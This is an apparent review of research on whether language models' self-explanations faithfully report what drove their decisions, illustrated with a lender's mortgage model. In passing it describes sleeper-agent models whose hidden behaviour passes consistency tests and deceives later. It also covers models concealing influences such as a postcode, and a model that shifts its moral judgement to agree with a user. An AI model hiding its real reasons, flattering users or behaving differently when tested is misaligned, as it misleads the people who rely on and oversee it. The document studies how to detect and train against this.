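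In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 listed several factors, including low pay and an entry-level job. In the paired case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new decision correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Sonnet 4.5's.

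Overall, models' own explanations did better in every family, by between 1.7 percentage points of normalised gain (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5). The Gemma 3 models do not write hidden reasoning before they answer, so their advantage cannot come from rereading it. The team takes the advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than outsiders can, though researchers more widely dispute whether models have such access.

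In each family, roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when observers saw other models' explanations instead of the model's own. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. So observers could have learned most of the same information from another capable model's explanation of the same decision.

The size of the gain also depends on the observer. The three weaker observers improved by 11 to 12 percentage points, and the two stronger ones by about 5. Without explanations, all five predicted too often that the model would change its decision. When Qwen 3 32B was the observer, it wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the decision stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20.4%. Some of the gain therefore came from correcting the observers' bias, which a loan officer might not share.

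People seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first after seeing its answer to a related question, then after also seeing its explanation of that answer. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference too small for a study of this size to measure reliably, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

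The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, and badly when it was persuasive but irrelevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and these matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. This is a reason for caution about the larger gains that Mayne and colleagues measured using only language models as observers.

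### Explanations after the answer, chains of thought and feature attributions

The employee might have other explanations to choose from, such as the model's chain of thought, if it is visible, or feature attributions that the lender computes and puts into words. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation written after the answer can describe the decision accurately without having influenced it.

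Three studies from 2026 compare explanations given after the answer with chains of thought. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* covers eight open models that answer questions about images. The second study is part of Hong and Roth's work on yes-or-no questions and used language models as the observers. In the third, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small open models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia.

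| Test | Explanation after the answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Images, everyday questions (correlation) | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| Images, does the picture support a statement? (correlation) | 0.264 | 0.129 |
| Yes-or-no questions, weaker observer (gain in percentage points) | 31.5 | 30.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions, stronger observer (gain in percentage points) | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| Questions about a passage (gain in percentage points) | 2.8 to 4.5 | 18.4 to 24.0 |

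The image study ran a mention test by using an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each picture. It then correlated the shift in the model's answer probabilities with whether the explanations mentioned the object. Explanations given after the answer correlated more strongly in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The two prompts sometimes led to different answers, so the study repeated the comparison on pictures where the answers agreed, and the average gap shrank only from 0.119 to 0.110. Even so, a correlation of 0.3 is weak, and many explanations still omitted objects that affected the answer or mentioned ones that did not.

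Mayne and colleagues also found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations helped observers more than their chains of thought did. They suggest that length may be one reason, as the chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so observers had to search more text for the relevant parts. Another possible reason is that the models were asked to identify what was important only when writing the explanations. In the image study, by contrast, the team got the chains by prompting for visible reasoning, and switched off the models' built-in reasoning where it could.

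The study of Wikipedia passages has the opposite result, probably because of how it chose its follow-up questions. Hong and Roth had the observer predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. A chain of thought often goes through the passage in some detail, which can help with the second question even if it reveals little about why the model gave its first answer. They checked this by giving the observer one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict a different model's answers. The chains from Llama 3 8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of the improvement was therefore not specific to Llama.

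The same study also tested feature attributions. Hong and Roth altered parts of each passage and measured the effect on the model's answer. They then used a fixed template to name the most influential sentence as the one the model mainly relied on. This raised the observer's accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points, several times the gain from explanations the models wrote after answering. Naming the most influential word or fragment instead barely changed accuracy (−1.1 to 0.6 points).

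The gain dropped to between 1.7 and 2.4 points when GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the attribution results as a more fluent sentence. The stilted template did better because it quoted the evidence. For long documents, the lender might therefore learn more by measuring which sentence affected the decision than by asking the model, although measuring requires repeated runs. However, these results cover small models and short passages, and a mortgage form has few full sentences to quote.

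### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they can only show *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's explanations fit its decisions. A model could use separate parameters to decide and to explain and still produce outputs that agree, so self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

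Parcalabescu and Frank support this by running the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The tests gave widely different results, which would be surprising if they all measured the same property. They then propose a way to examine more closely how a model uses its input. They estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and score how well the two sets of contributions agree. But they make these estimates by hiding parts of the input and observing the output, and they class the method as another measure of self-consistency.

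The objection's importance depends on what someone needs to know. If the mortgage model's explanations reliably mentioned the postcode whenever it changed a decision, the lender would have the warning it wanted, whatever happened inside the model. The objection is much stronger for a model that might behave differently during testing. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that their ordinary outputs do not reveal. Such a model could pass a consistency test and still deceive people afterwards.

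Mayne and colleagues do not really refute this objection. They instead call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. Their swap shows that the explanations contain some information specific to the model, which plausible text alone would not provide, but not whether the model retrieved that information from the original decision or judged the case again when explaining it.

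Herrewijnen and colleagues raise more practical problems with tests that alter the input, including randomness. A model may give different answers to the same question, so a decision that flips after an edit might have flipped without it. Siegel and colleagues reduced this problem by having the models always choose the most probable next token. Mayne and colleagues estimated its size by running two models repeatedly and calculating the score of an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. That observer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual scores of 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains some but less than half of the shortfall. A fully faithful explanation would also include the possibility that the decision could have gone the other way, but Mayne and colleagues never saw a model include this.

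Another problem is that a small change in wording can alter an answer even when the meaning stays the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of removing a comma. This may also explain the "greyish building" result, since we can't tell from a single insertion whether the colour mattered or whether any extra word there would have had the same effect.

The image study checked whether editing alone changed answers by having the image editor reproduce 500 pictures without removing anything. One model, Qwen 3.5 9B, still changed 3.6% of its answers. When the editor removed an object from the same pictures, the model changed 9.4%. Removing objects clearly had its own effect, but editing alone changed enough answers that not every change can be attributed to the missing object.

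Mayne and colleagues tested sensitivity to the prompt's wording by rewriting its opening for Qwen 3 32B, for instance to address the model as a cardiologist instead of a diagnosis assistant. Across three datasets, the three versions gave gains of 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, differences small enough to be noise. The overall score seems fairly stable for that model, although individual decisions could still depend on the wording.

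Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that artificial edits can produce text unlike anything the model would normally receive. The model may then refuse to answer, or ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Drawing both cases from real records, as Mayne and colleagues did for most of their datasets, largely avoids unnatural text, but the model may still ignore parts of a realistic case. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss prediction tests, so their criticisms apply most directly to tests that delete or insert words.

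The lender can take similar precautions when testing the effect of the postcode. It can run the unchanged form several times to see how often the decision changes by chance, then try several postcodes, including some from areas much like the applicant's own. If the model nearly always declines the original form and nearly always approves it with a postcode from a wealthier area, chance and wording are unlikely to explain the difference. The lender can then fairly ask why the model's explanation included only debts.

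## What does a model learn when it is fine-tuned on ready-made explanations?

Suppose the lender wants its model to write better explanations. Its loan officers have recorded reasons for thousands of past decisions, so the lender fine-tunes the model on those records. Early researchers relied on this kind of data because language models could not yet explain a decision on request.

### How the training works

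Each training example contains an input x, the correct label y\* and a reason z\* that a person wrote for that label. One of the lender's examples might be an application form, the label "Declined" and the reason "Debts too high for stated income". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example:

Loss = −log p(y\* | x) − Σᵢ log p(z\*ᵢ | x, y\*, z\*₁, …, z\*ᵢ₋₁)

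The first term is the loss on the label, and the second adds up the losses on the tokens of the reason. If the model gives the token "Debts" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds 0.11.

This formula does not include the model's own decision. While the model learns to write reasons, it is given the correct label y\*, even for applications where it would have chosen the opposite. The two terms can also shrink independently. If postcodes predict past refusals well and the officers always wrote about debts, the model can reduce the first term by relying on postcodes and the second by writing about debts, and the loss does not penalise the mismatch.

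*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar objection to how researchers scored these models. The most common score was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written one. If the correct answer is A and the model picks B, an explanation that defends A will score higher than one that defends B, because the human-written explanation defends A, so the score rewards plausibility, as the training does.

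### The early datasets and models

The e-SNLI dataset of 2018 has about 570,000 explanations. People wrote them to justify the labels already given to sentence pairs in an earlier dataset, SNLI. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) includes a pair in which a woman walking her dog in the park implies that a person is in the park. The written explanation is that a woman is a person and that walking in the park implies being there.

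Both e-SNLI models compared earlier, the one that decides first and the one that explains first, learned from these explanations. Camburu later searched automatically for inputs that would make a model trained on e-SNLI generate contradictory explanations, and found a significant number. A contradictory pair might be "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image." Camburu concludes that either these contradictory explanations do not describe how the model decides, or the model has learned a flawed way of deciding.

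*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a smaller dataset of explanations for the answers to multiple-choice questions. Its first version has 8,560 explanations. Crowdworkers saw each question with its correct answer, highlighted the relevant words and wrote why that answer was the most appropriate. The team rejected formulaic explanations, such as those saying that the answer was the only correct option, but many poor ones remained. For example, one question asks what a girl thought boys had, and the explanation for the correct answer, "cooties", is "american horror comedy film directed".

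Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to write an explanation, and then gave the question, the explanation and the options to BERT, a separate classifier from Google. The explanations raised BERT's accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. But the explanations lowered its accuracy from 56.7% to 55.7% on the test questions of a harder version, which had five options instead of three.

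Some of the classifier's mistakes show that an explanation and a decision can be only loosely connected, even when the explanation comes first. One question was where to store spare linens near your socks. GPT's explanation was that a dresser drawer is the only place for them, but BERT chose a different option. The explanations did affect BERT's answers, though. When the team replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%.

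In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a self-rationalising model, a single model that produces the label and the reason together. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model that takes text as input and produces text as output. When an input began with the word "explain", they trained the model to output the label followed by a reason, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Otherwise, they trained it to output only the label. The method required no change to T5's architecture or its usual loss.

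Raters judged that 90% of the explanations from the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, supported the predicted label on e-SNLI, compared with 78% of the dataset's own human explanations. On CoS-E, the model's explanations also did better than the human ones, but both rates were much lower, at 30% and 16%.

The model needed very few explanations to reach this level. Narang and colleagues removed all but 100 explanations from the training data while keeping every label. On e-SNLI, the model still had a higher BLEU score than the previous best model, and on CoS-E its score hardly changed. In another experiment, a model trained on e-SNLI's explanations explained sentence pairs from a different dataset, for which it had seen only labels. Raters accepted 82% of those explanations.

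These results suggest that T5 could already write sensible reasons after its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly taught it when to give them and in what form. Quoting the passages that supported a label was harder to learn. When the model was fine-tuned on close to 100 examples, its score for quoting from film reviews fell almost to zero. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

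### Explanations that give away the label

An explanation can appear to support a label mainly because it repeats the label. In CoS-E, 58% of the human explanations contain the correct answer. For e-SNLI, Rajani and colleagues cite a classifier that chose the right label 96.83% of the time from the human explanation alone.

An explanation leaks the label if an observer can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues call this *label leakage* and estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI.

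A good explanation of a refusal will usually make clear that the application was refused, so leakage is not a fault in itself. But it can ruin a test in which the observer has to predict the decision being explained. An observer who read "We declined this application because it did not meet our criteria" would get a perfect score without learning anything about how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by having observers predict a different decision from the one explained.

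Hase and colleagues correct for leakage by measuring the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations. The *leakage-adjusted simulatability* score, or LAS, is the average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of the lender's 1,000 explanations leak, and these raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 98%. The other 100 are confusing and lower it from 70% to 66%. The overall gain is 24.8 percentage points, but the LAS is (28 − 4) / 2 = 12 points, because the two groups count equally.

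The team compared four ways of training T5 to explain. In the best one, T5 wrote a separate explanation for each possible answer, then a second model read the question and the explanations and chose an answer. In the lender's case, one explanation would argue for approval and another for refusal. Explanations produced this way had about as high an LAS as human ones.

A high LAS doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. If a model is usually right, any explanation that makes the correct answer clearer will help an observer predict the model's answer, even if the model reached that answer for other reasons.

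### Explaining a rule correctly without following it

Wiegreffe and colleagues raised the concern that labelling and explaining may be separate skills inside a network. This is hard to check on commonsense questions, because nobody can write down the rule that leads to the right answer. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) therefore wrote their own rules and taught them to models.

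One rule was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no comparisons in which each result determines the next. The tree took two numbers as input and, after up to seven comparisons, assigned the pair to class 0 or class 1. The team fine-tuned five open language models on 2,000 inputs. For each input, the models learned to respond to the command "ANSWER" with the class alone, and to "EXPLAIN" with the comparisons followed by the class. The models produced the answer and the explanation separately, so neither could influence the other.

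A second decision tree decided mortgage applications. The applicants' details came from real US records, but the team invented the rule. According to one explanation, the mortgage is issued because the loan is more than 79% of the property's value, the income is below $110,000, the applicant is 34 or younger, and debts take up no more than 40% of income.

The table gives the range across the five models, each tested on 200 new inputs. An explanation counts as correct if it ends with the right class.

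| Task and method | Correct answers | Correct explanations | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tree, answer and explanation only | 45–52% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| Number tree, with shared reasoning | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |
| Mortgage tree, answer and explanation only | 81–86.5% | 93.5–99% | 82–87.5% |
| Mortgage tree, with shared reasoning | 97–100% | 97–100% | 100% |

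On the number tree, the models without shared reasoning explained the rule almost perfectly but answered no better than chance. A model can work through the tree one step at a time in an explanation, because it writes down each comparison before moving on to the next. To answer, it has to produce the class immediately, which these models had not learned to do. Their explanations described the rule behind the training data, but their answers did not come from that rule. The two agreed on about half of the inputs, mostly by chance.

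The mortgage tree was easier, and the models answered most applications correctly, but for roughly one application in six, the explanation ended with the opposite verdict to the model's answer. Read on their own, the explanations were orderly and nearly always right about the lender's policy.

For the shared-reasoning method, the team trained the models to write a short code before anything else. The code for the mortgage above is "1,0,0,0,1", where the first four digits record the results of the four comparisons and the last is the verdict. The answer then comes from p(y | x, r) and the explanation from p(z | x, r), where r is the code. The model can copy from r for both, which is easier than working out the class again.

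Cahlik and colleagues checked for copying by randomly flipping digits in the codes that one model, Llama 3 8B, had written for the number tree. Almost all the changes carried over into both the model's answers and its explanations.

On the number tree, this lowered the average share of explanations that were correct about the rule from about 98% to 80%, because the code left out detail and mistakes built up along the tree. Llama 3 8B got 99.5% of the first comparisons right but only 74.5% of the seventh. However, its explanations now repeated the mistakes in the code that its answers were based on, which would help someone trying to find out why an answer was wrong.

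This near-perfect agreement doesn't show that the model used the comparisons, because the code ends with the verdict and the model could simply copy its answer from the last digit. The team flipped both comparison digits and verdict digits but reported the results together, so we can't tell how much the comparisons affected the answer.

As with a chain of thought, agreement does not show how the model arrived at the code. The lender's model might write the digit for "debts too high" because of the applicant's postcode. The model can still read the whole form when it answers, whereas some self-explaining models restrict what information can affect the decision.

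### Why researchers turned to prompting

Collecting explanations for every task was expensive, so Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could explain their answers after training on only 48 examples per task, in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*. The four tasks were labelling sentence pairs, answering commonsense questions, identifying the more nonsensical of two sentences, and deciding whether a social media post was offensive.

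The team fine-tuned models of up to about 3 billion parameters on the 48 examples. It also prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with as many of those examples as would fit (28 to 45). Raters then judged whether each explanation justified the answer, and the team converted their ratings to scores from 0 to 100.

| Source of the explanations | Average plausibility |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, 3 billion parameters | 43.4 |
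| Prompted GPT-3 | 50.6 |
| People | 76.3 |

GPT-3, which was not fine-tuned, wrote more plausible explanations than the fine-tuned model but answered less accurately on three of the four tasks. It labelled 65.4% of sentence pairs correctly, compared with 87.4% for the fine-tuned model. The raters saw only explanations of correct answers, so GPT-3's additional mistakes did not lower its plausibility ratings.

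The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, because GPT-3 was also about 60 times as large. Size also helped the fine-tuned models, whose average plausibility rose by 14.8 points from the smallest (about 200 million parameters) to the largest.

The averages also slightly overstate how plausible the explanations from every source were. For inoffensive posts, the models scored above 90, but they only had to learn a stock sentence saying that the post does not imply anything offensive. On offensive posts, the fine-tuned model scored 33.8, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and people scored 64.9. The raters often disagreed, especially about GPT-3's answers to commonsense questions. Marasović and colleagues measured only plausibility, so their results don't show which method produced more faithful explanations.

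*Explanation in the Era of LLMs* (Chen and Lyu, 2024), a conference tutorial, presents joint training on labels and reasons as the traditional method and prompting as the one that takes fewer resources. Chen and Lyu credit joint training with one advantage, that human explanations can steer a model towards using the right evidence. For the lender, this would mean training the model to decide on debts and income, in the hope that it would rely less on postcodes. The loss does not guarantee this, so the lender would still have to test whether the postcode affected decisions after training.

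### What fine-tuning on explanations is used for now

Current models can write plausible explanations without being fine-tuned on explanations, but further training for another purpose can damage that ability. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this damage in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The main task was to predict from a hospital discharge note whether a patient would die within 30 or 90 days. Doctors need a probability for this, so the team first trained the model only to classify. After 11 passes through the training data, the model had almost lost the ability to write and produced nonsense such as "Pom Pom Pom".

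The alternative, CLSGen, trains the model to classify and explain at the same time. A small added network calculates a probability from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The model then writes an explanation, followed by a label in words. The loss is the sum of the classification loss and the loss on the text.

Another language model wrote the explanations in the training data. It read each note and made up to five attempts at an explanation and a prediction. The team kept the first well-formed explanation whose prediction matched what had happened to the patient, and dropped the case if there was none. This is cheaper than hiring writers, but the fine-tuned model is still trained to produce a reason for the correct label.

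Yoon and colleagues describe a patient who leaves hospital in a stable condition and dies in a car crash on the way home. Nothing in the discharge note predicts the death, so a model that had to explain it would have to invent a cause. They suggest that dropping cases without a successful explanation may remove some of this noise, although it also removes examples of the rarer outcome, death.

After training, CLSGen could still write text, and it predicted deaths within 30 days with an AUC of 0.859. A much simpler network, which could not explain its predictions, scored 0.858. When another language model inferred the label from CLSGen's explanations, its answer matched the label CLSGen had written in more than 99.8% of the mortality cases it could evaluate.

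The written label did not always match the calculated probability. The team turned each probability into a yes-or-no prediction and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 for both the 30-day and the 90-day predictions. Yoon and colleagues note that kappa depends on the cut-off between yes and no, but choosing cut-offs to maximise agreement on separate data barely changed it. Some patients would therefore have a probability on one side of the cut-off and an explanation supporting the opposite prediction.

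The probability comes first, so the explanation cannot have contributed to it. The team did not test whether the explanations named the details in the note that raised or lowered the probability.

Some researchers now give the explainer information about what influenced the decision. One method in Sun's thesis, G-TEx, finds the parts of the input that were most important to the model's prediction, feeds them to the explainer through an added layer, and fine-tunes the explainer to use them. The resulting explanations did better on a mention test. A more direct approach is to train the explainer on measurements of the model's own behaviour instead of people's reasons.

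## Can fine-tuning teach a model to report what drove its decisions?

The lender has to experiment on the model to collect examples of its actual reasons instead of loan officers' reasons. The lender can change part of the input, or some of the activations inside the model, and record whether the decision changes. It can then train a model to put the results into words.

For the declined mortgage application, the lender could rerun the form with a different postcode, then with the original postcode and lower debts. Repeating this for many forms would give training examples like these:

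| Form | Rerun with another postcode | Rerun with lower debts | Explanation the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, declined | Approved | Declined | "The postcode led to this refusal. Lower debts would not have changed it." |
| B, declined | Declined | Approved | "The debts led to this refusal. Another postcode would not have changed it." |

The lender needs forms like B as well as forms like A. Without them, the model could learn to cite the postcode for every refusal. The examples also describe only one model, and another might decline form A because of the debts, so the lender would have to repeat the reruns on that model before training an explainer for it.

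### Training a copy to explain the original

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to answer three kinds of question about a model:

- What does a feature respond to? A feature is a pattern in the activations. If one is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- What would happen if some of the activations were different? The team took activations from "Rome is the capital of", put them into the model while it processed "Paris is the capital of", and checked whether its next word changed, for example from "France" to "Italy".
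- Would the answer change without part of the input? The team added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and compared the model's answers with and without it.

In each case, an experiment on the model supplies the answer that the explainer should learn. Let M be the model under study, q the question and T(M, q) the result of the experiment. The loss for one question is

Loss = −log p_E(T(M, q) | q)

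where p_E is the probability that the explainer gives to that result. In the loss for ready-made explanations, a person's reason stood in the place of T(M, q).

The team keeps M's weights frozen and trains a copy of M, or a different model, to explain M. The lender could likewise leave its mortgage model unchanged and train a copy to explain the original's decisions.

The first test used features of Llama 3.1 8B that were not in the explainers' training data. A language model scored each description from 0 to 100 for its similarity to an existing label.

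| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Label of the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without training | 40.1 |

Training nearly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's score, to well above what it could have achieved by copying the nearest label it had seen. But two close variants of the model explained its features just as well. The much larger 70B model scored only 63.9 until the team trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Similar activations therefore seem to help an explainer more than size does.

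The hint questions are the closest to the lender's problem. An answer was fully correct if it stated both whether Qwen 3 8B, the model under study, would change its choice without the hint and what the new choice would be. A trained copy of Qwen was fully correct 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 8.9% for Qwen without training. The team chose questions so that the hint changed Qwen's choice about half the time, but the untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

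The copy started with the same weights as the original, so it may have succeeded by working out how it would answer without the hint. The lender would still find such predictions useful. A bigger limitation is that the question specified which part of the input to consider, so a lender would have to think of postcodes before it could ask its model about them.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, instead trained models to pick out the influential word themselves. To find it, the team hid each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's decision, ŷ, fell:

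Influence of word w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Suppose a model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative with a probability of 0.95, and hiding "hate" reduces this to 0.40. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55. If no other word has a larger influence, the model learns to answer "hate" when someone asks for the most important word.

Doi and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if hiding the named word changed the model's decision. On social media posts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 14.0% to 25.5% for one with 13 billion. Training the models on the correct labels for the posts had almost no effect on that share.

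These rates look low partly because no single word determines the decision for most posts. Even the words the team had found by measurement changed only about a third of the decisions. The improvement carried over to other kinds of explanation, such as rewriting a sentence to reverse the decision. It was less consistent on other tasks, and on news articles the smaller model became worse at naming the important word.

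### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

A model might correctly answer a question about the postcode but leave the postcode out when asked for its reasons. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer.

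They began with supervised training, in which a model learns from examples of the right response, to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. Llama also improved, but the paper gives different figures in its text and tables. When asked to explain their answers, the trained models still often failed to disclose the influence, giving generic reasons or writing that the inserted word had made no difference.

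The team then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own text and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 16 explanations for each answer, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. As in the mortgage example, the model wrote its explanations after answering.

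The table shows Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, before and after reinforcement learning. The new datasets contain kinds of questions that were not in the models' training data.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen 3 8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
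| Qwen 3 8B, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The paper's text gives the scores of 0.66 and 0.61 for supervised training too, but the tables show that they come from reinforcement learning.

Both models learned to disclose influences on familiar kinds of question, but on new datasets they clearly improved only for opinions. Training on one kind of insertion also did little to help them disclose the other. The one noticeable gain was in Llama's score on random words, which rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions. (The paper's text describes this transfer as going from random words to opinions.) If the lender trained its model to disclose the effect of postcodes, it could not assume that the model would also disclose the effect of an applicant's religion.

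Some of the gain may also come from a change in wording. In one example, Qwen had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and the inserted word was "smilingly". Before training, Qwen explained that the sentence introduced "the idea of smiling", which the automatic check did not count as a mention. After training on opinions, Qwen wrote nearly the same explanation but repeated the word "smilingly", which the check counted.

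Training made the explanations shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to lose the reward by mentioning something irrelevant, but it may also leave out context that a loan officer needs. The team found no sign that the models were earning rewards by copying larger parts of the question.

Developers can also train a model to disclose influences in the chain of thought it writes before answering. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model questions containing cues, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the monitor, read the chain of thought and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the monitor was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times to make the monitor's prediction correct.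 The researchers then trained the first model towards the successful version and away from the original.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut when their husband had said he was saving it, and adds that they don't think it was. Before training, the model reasoned that this was a minor matter and agreed. After training, it wrote that people would typically find this unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. Its answer stayed the same because the method rewards a model for admitting that it followed a cue, whether or not it should have.

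To score the monitor, Hase and Potts combined two rates:

Score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified)

Training raised this score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On one of them, the monitor detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

Training on cues helped with new cues that resembled the old ones, but much less with other changes to the input. When a cue argued against an answer instead of for one, training raised the score only from 53% to 57%. When the two versions of a question differed in more varied ways, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the monitor's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from more predictable answers, not more informative reasoning.

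A model may also have an incentive to hide an influence if admitting it would lower the score for its answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, 2025) addressed this by training a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" on request after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer. Training made the confessions modestly more honest. Because the confessions cover compliance with instructions, a mortgage model would have more reason to confess to using the postcode if its instructions had forbidden it.

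### Reporting general preferences

The lender may also want to know how much weight its model gives to postcodes in general. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report such weights. They first trained the models to have preferences that nobody could guess.

They invented 100 characters, each with one type of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The team gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. If oᵢ is an option's value on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight, Macbeth prefers the option with the higher total:

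Total = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. It then estimated the weights the models had learned from a new set of their choices. In separate sessions, it asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute, so they couldn't infer the weights from choices they had just made.

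For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54. For the original GPT-4o, which had never seen the characters' choices, it was 0.10 on the same question. The fine-tuned model's reports must therefore have depended on something it had learned from the choices.

The team then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.74, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.50 to 0.75. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 55% of the variance in the weights, up from 29%.

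This training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what such a person would like. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This result is encouraging for the lender, because nobody deliberately taught its model to use postcodes either. But the characters' preferences were not random, so the models could have predicted some of them from common sense.

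Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models found the weights by introspection. Training on the choices may have taught the models to describe the preferences as well as act on them. Either way, the reports cover a type of decision, not a particular case. The lender could learn from them that its model tends to penalise certain postcodes, but not whether the postcode decided this application.

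### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

If models can describe themselves better than outsiders can, the lender has a reason to train the mortgage model, or a copy of it, to explain the decisions instead of choosing the most capable model available.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models to predict their own behaviour. One question asked what the second letter of the model's reply would be if it had to continue the phrase "Early in 1931, the". The models had to answer without writing out the reply or any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

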